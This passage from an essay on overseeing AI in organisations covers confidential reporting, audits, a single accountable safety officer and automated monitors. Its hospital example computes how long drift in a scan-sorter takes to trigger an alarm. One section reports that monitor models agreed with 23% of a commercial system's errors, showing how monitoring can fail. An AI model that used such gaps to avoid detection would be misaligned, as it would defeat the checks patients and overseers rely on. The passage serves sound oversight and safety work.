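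### Confidential reporting

Blind readings take up staff time, whereas a confidential reporting system collects what staff already know. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. Reports rose sharply after Denmark protected its controllers from punishment, which suggests that many mistakes had gone unreported because controllers were afraid.

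Kasneci and Kasneci recommend similar channels for AI, covering near misses as well as accidents. These would help most with errors that a reviewer approved, which fear of blame is most likely to hide, but not with errors that the reviewer never notices.

Staff also need a reason to think reporting is worthwhile. Some of the nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study gave up because their suggestions had led to nothing. At the Mayo Clinic, staff who report an AI error receive a message when the team has resolved it. That seems an easy improvement to make, though Cook and colleagues don't measure whether it leads to more reports.

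Confidentiality weakens accountability because a patient may never learn who made the mistake. A hospital can limit this problem by keeping only the report confidential, so investigators may still use the patient's records and other evidence.

### Outside audits

Outsiders have less reason to defend a system and may ask questions that insiders have not. The University of Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model found a weakness that routine use at hundreds of hospitals had not revealed.

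A hospital could have a system audited on the hospital's own past scans before buying it. The audit might show that the system performs badly with the hospital's scanners, but it can't show how the system will perform after someone changes the settings two years later, so it has to be repeated. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* discusses American mammography law as a possible model, because the law requires continuing reviews of equipment, staff and image quality.

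Auditors also need access. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an auditor who can only submit inputs and look at outputs may be unable to examine a system rigorously. An organisation may not allow even that much access. Spain, for example, refused to let outsiders audit VioGén.

They also suggest auditing the whole organisation by introducing a fault into a realistic workflow and seeing whether staff detect it, escalate it and recover. For example, a hospital could run a copy of its scan-sorter on altered images for a month, with no effect on patients, and record when the problem reached someone who could repair it. That would measure the detection delay directly, which audits of the software alone can't do.

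### One answerable person

Kasneci and Kasneci want each organisation to name a person responsible for the safety of the whole system and to decide in advance at what level of failure it will stop the system. The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, instead divides oversight among several roles. In its example of AI that looks for bleeding on head scans, the radiologist overrides single results and a clinical safety officer reviews patterns. A committee can restrict the system to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it and inform the company that sold it. The framework also adds compliance oversight, in which staff enforce laws and contracts, to real-time and systemic oversight.

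The two proposals are compatible if several people do the work and one of them answers for whether it gets done. Gaube and colleagues found a reason for this arrangement when they applied their template to a hiring system with two official overseers, each of whom might have left the job to the other. They tried the template on four kinds of system, but only to describe how each was overseen, so nobody knows whether organisations that use it find faults sooner.

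The best evidence for naming one person is indirect. Cymek's participants checked more when they expected feedback on their own performance, and the volunteer's dilemma disappears if everyone knows whose job it is to report. But a hospital might appoint a safety officer and give her no budget and no real power to stop anything, which would make her another moral crumple zone. A stopping rule agreed in advance gives her some protection, because she doesn't have to win an argument with a busy department each time she uses it, though the rule will sometimes stop a system that was working properly.

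### Where to put the effort

Few organisations can afford all these measures, and researchers disagree about which problem to tackle first.

To strengthen human review, Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at important decisions and help them regain an overall view of what an agent has done. They want deployers to train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them and preserve their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise without the autopilot. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, also proposes testing whether officials can still detect failures after using a system for a long time. He reports from his own research that people relied more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors.

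The best argument for this approach is that a reviewer may know something no software has recorded. Allegheny County's screeners had heard the calls, so they could reject scores that a monitor with the same faulty data might have accepted. Better working conditions would also improve every log that depends on reviewers' corrections. But there is little direct evidence that better conditions help reviewers detect faults sooner. When Faas et al. gave eight tutors a better interface, the tutors liked being able to choose which conversations to review and to share examples with colleagues. The study didn't test whether they found more of the assistant's mistakes.

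Green doubts that better conditions can be enough. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. He proposes that an agency justify the algorithm in a public report before using it. If the plan included human oversight, the agency would have to test the oversight in experiments, first with ordinary people, then with the professionals who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model for the approval step is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

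This proposal would prevent some faults from reaching the public and make the leaders who chose the system explain their choice. If Michigan had tested whether its investigators could recognise false fraud findings, it might have discovered the problem with averaged wages before accusing anyone. But a short experiment can't show how reviewers will behave after two uneventful years, or reveal faults that develop later. Green accepts that agencies must keep monitoring, including by tracking overrides, and says that how far oversight can improve is an open question.

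Agents produce far more material than people can read, and software doesn't get bored, which are both arguments for automated monitors. But a monitor may share the weaknesses of the system it checks. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used five other models to check a commercial system that looks for bleeds on 2,919 head scans, and treated disagreement among the models as a warning.

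| | Commercial system right | Commercial system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

All five models agreed with 138 of the system's 592 wrong answers, or 23%. Most of these scans showed either a very faint bleed or something that looked like one, so a tired radiologist might well have made the same mistake. Disagreement by itself was also a weak warning, since the system was right in 65% of the cases where at least one model disagreed. Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter thresholds for telling a radiologist to distrust a result.

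Somebody must also notice when the monitor fails. A person can do this with simple checks, without an endless series of monitors. She can make sure the monitor ran this week, as the Mayo Clinic team does with its algorithms, and feed it known errors to see whether it catches them.

Green's demand for evidence seems reasonable for a new system with serious consequences, because a person's presence alone is a poor guide to whether errors get caught. Once a system is running, monitoring and logging have the better record of finding faults, though both still need people who can recognise a wrong answer.

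### Two measures in the hospital

Suppose the hospital logs the score beside every signed report and checks its scanner settings once a week. It sends the scores and the results of the checks to a clinical safety officer, who can suspend the scan-sorter. The department sees 40 bleeds a week. The scan-sorter normally gives four of them low scores, but after the scanner settings change, it gives eight of them low scores. The radiologists still find every bleed, but the patients with low scores have waited longer than they should.

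The officer has set the log to raise an alarm when a week contains ten or more misses. If misses occur at random, following a Poisson distribution, a normal week has a 0.8% chance of reaching ten, so she can expect a false alarm about once every two years. After the change, that chance rises to 28%, so the alarm takes three and a half weeks on average to go off.

| Time after the change | What the officer receives | What she can do |
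|---|---|---|
| Up to one week | Notice that a scanner setting is outside the range the developer tested | Call the technician and the developer, and have radiologists read the affected scans in order of arrival |
| Three and a half weeks on average | Notice that misses have reached ten in a week | Suspend the system and send the developer the missed scans |

The notice about the settings comes sooner, but it doesn't show that the change has done harm. If she waits for the log, about 28 patients with bleeds will have received low scores by then, 14 more than usual. With both notices, she knows that misses have increased and has a good idea where to look for the cause.

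The new setting might also fall within the range the developer tested and still cause trouble when combined with something else. The officer would then have only the log, which is less sensitive if the low scores make radiologists careless. If they catch only half of the software's misses, the log would show two a week before the change and four a week after it. An alarm set to go off at seven in a week would give a false alarm about every four years, and would take nine weeks on average to go off after the change. By then, the software and the radiologists would both have missed 36 bleeds, none of which would be in the log.
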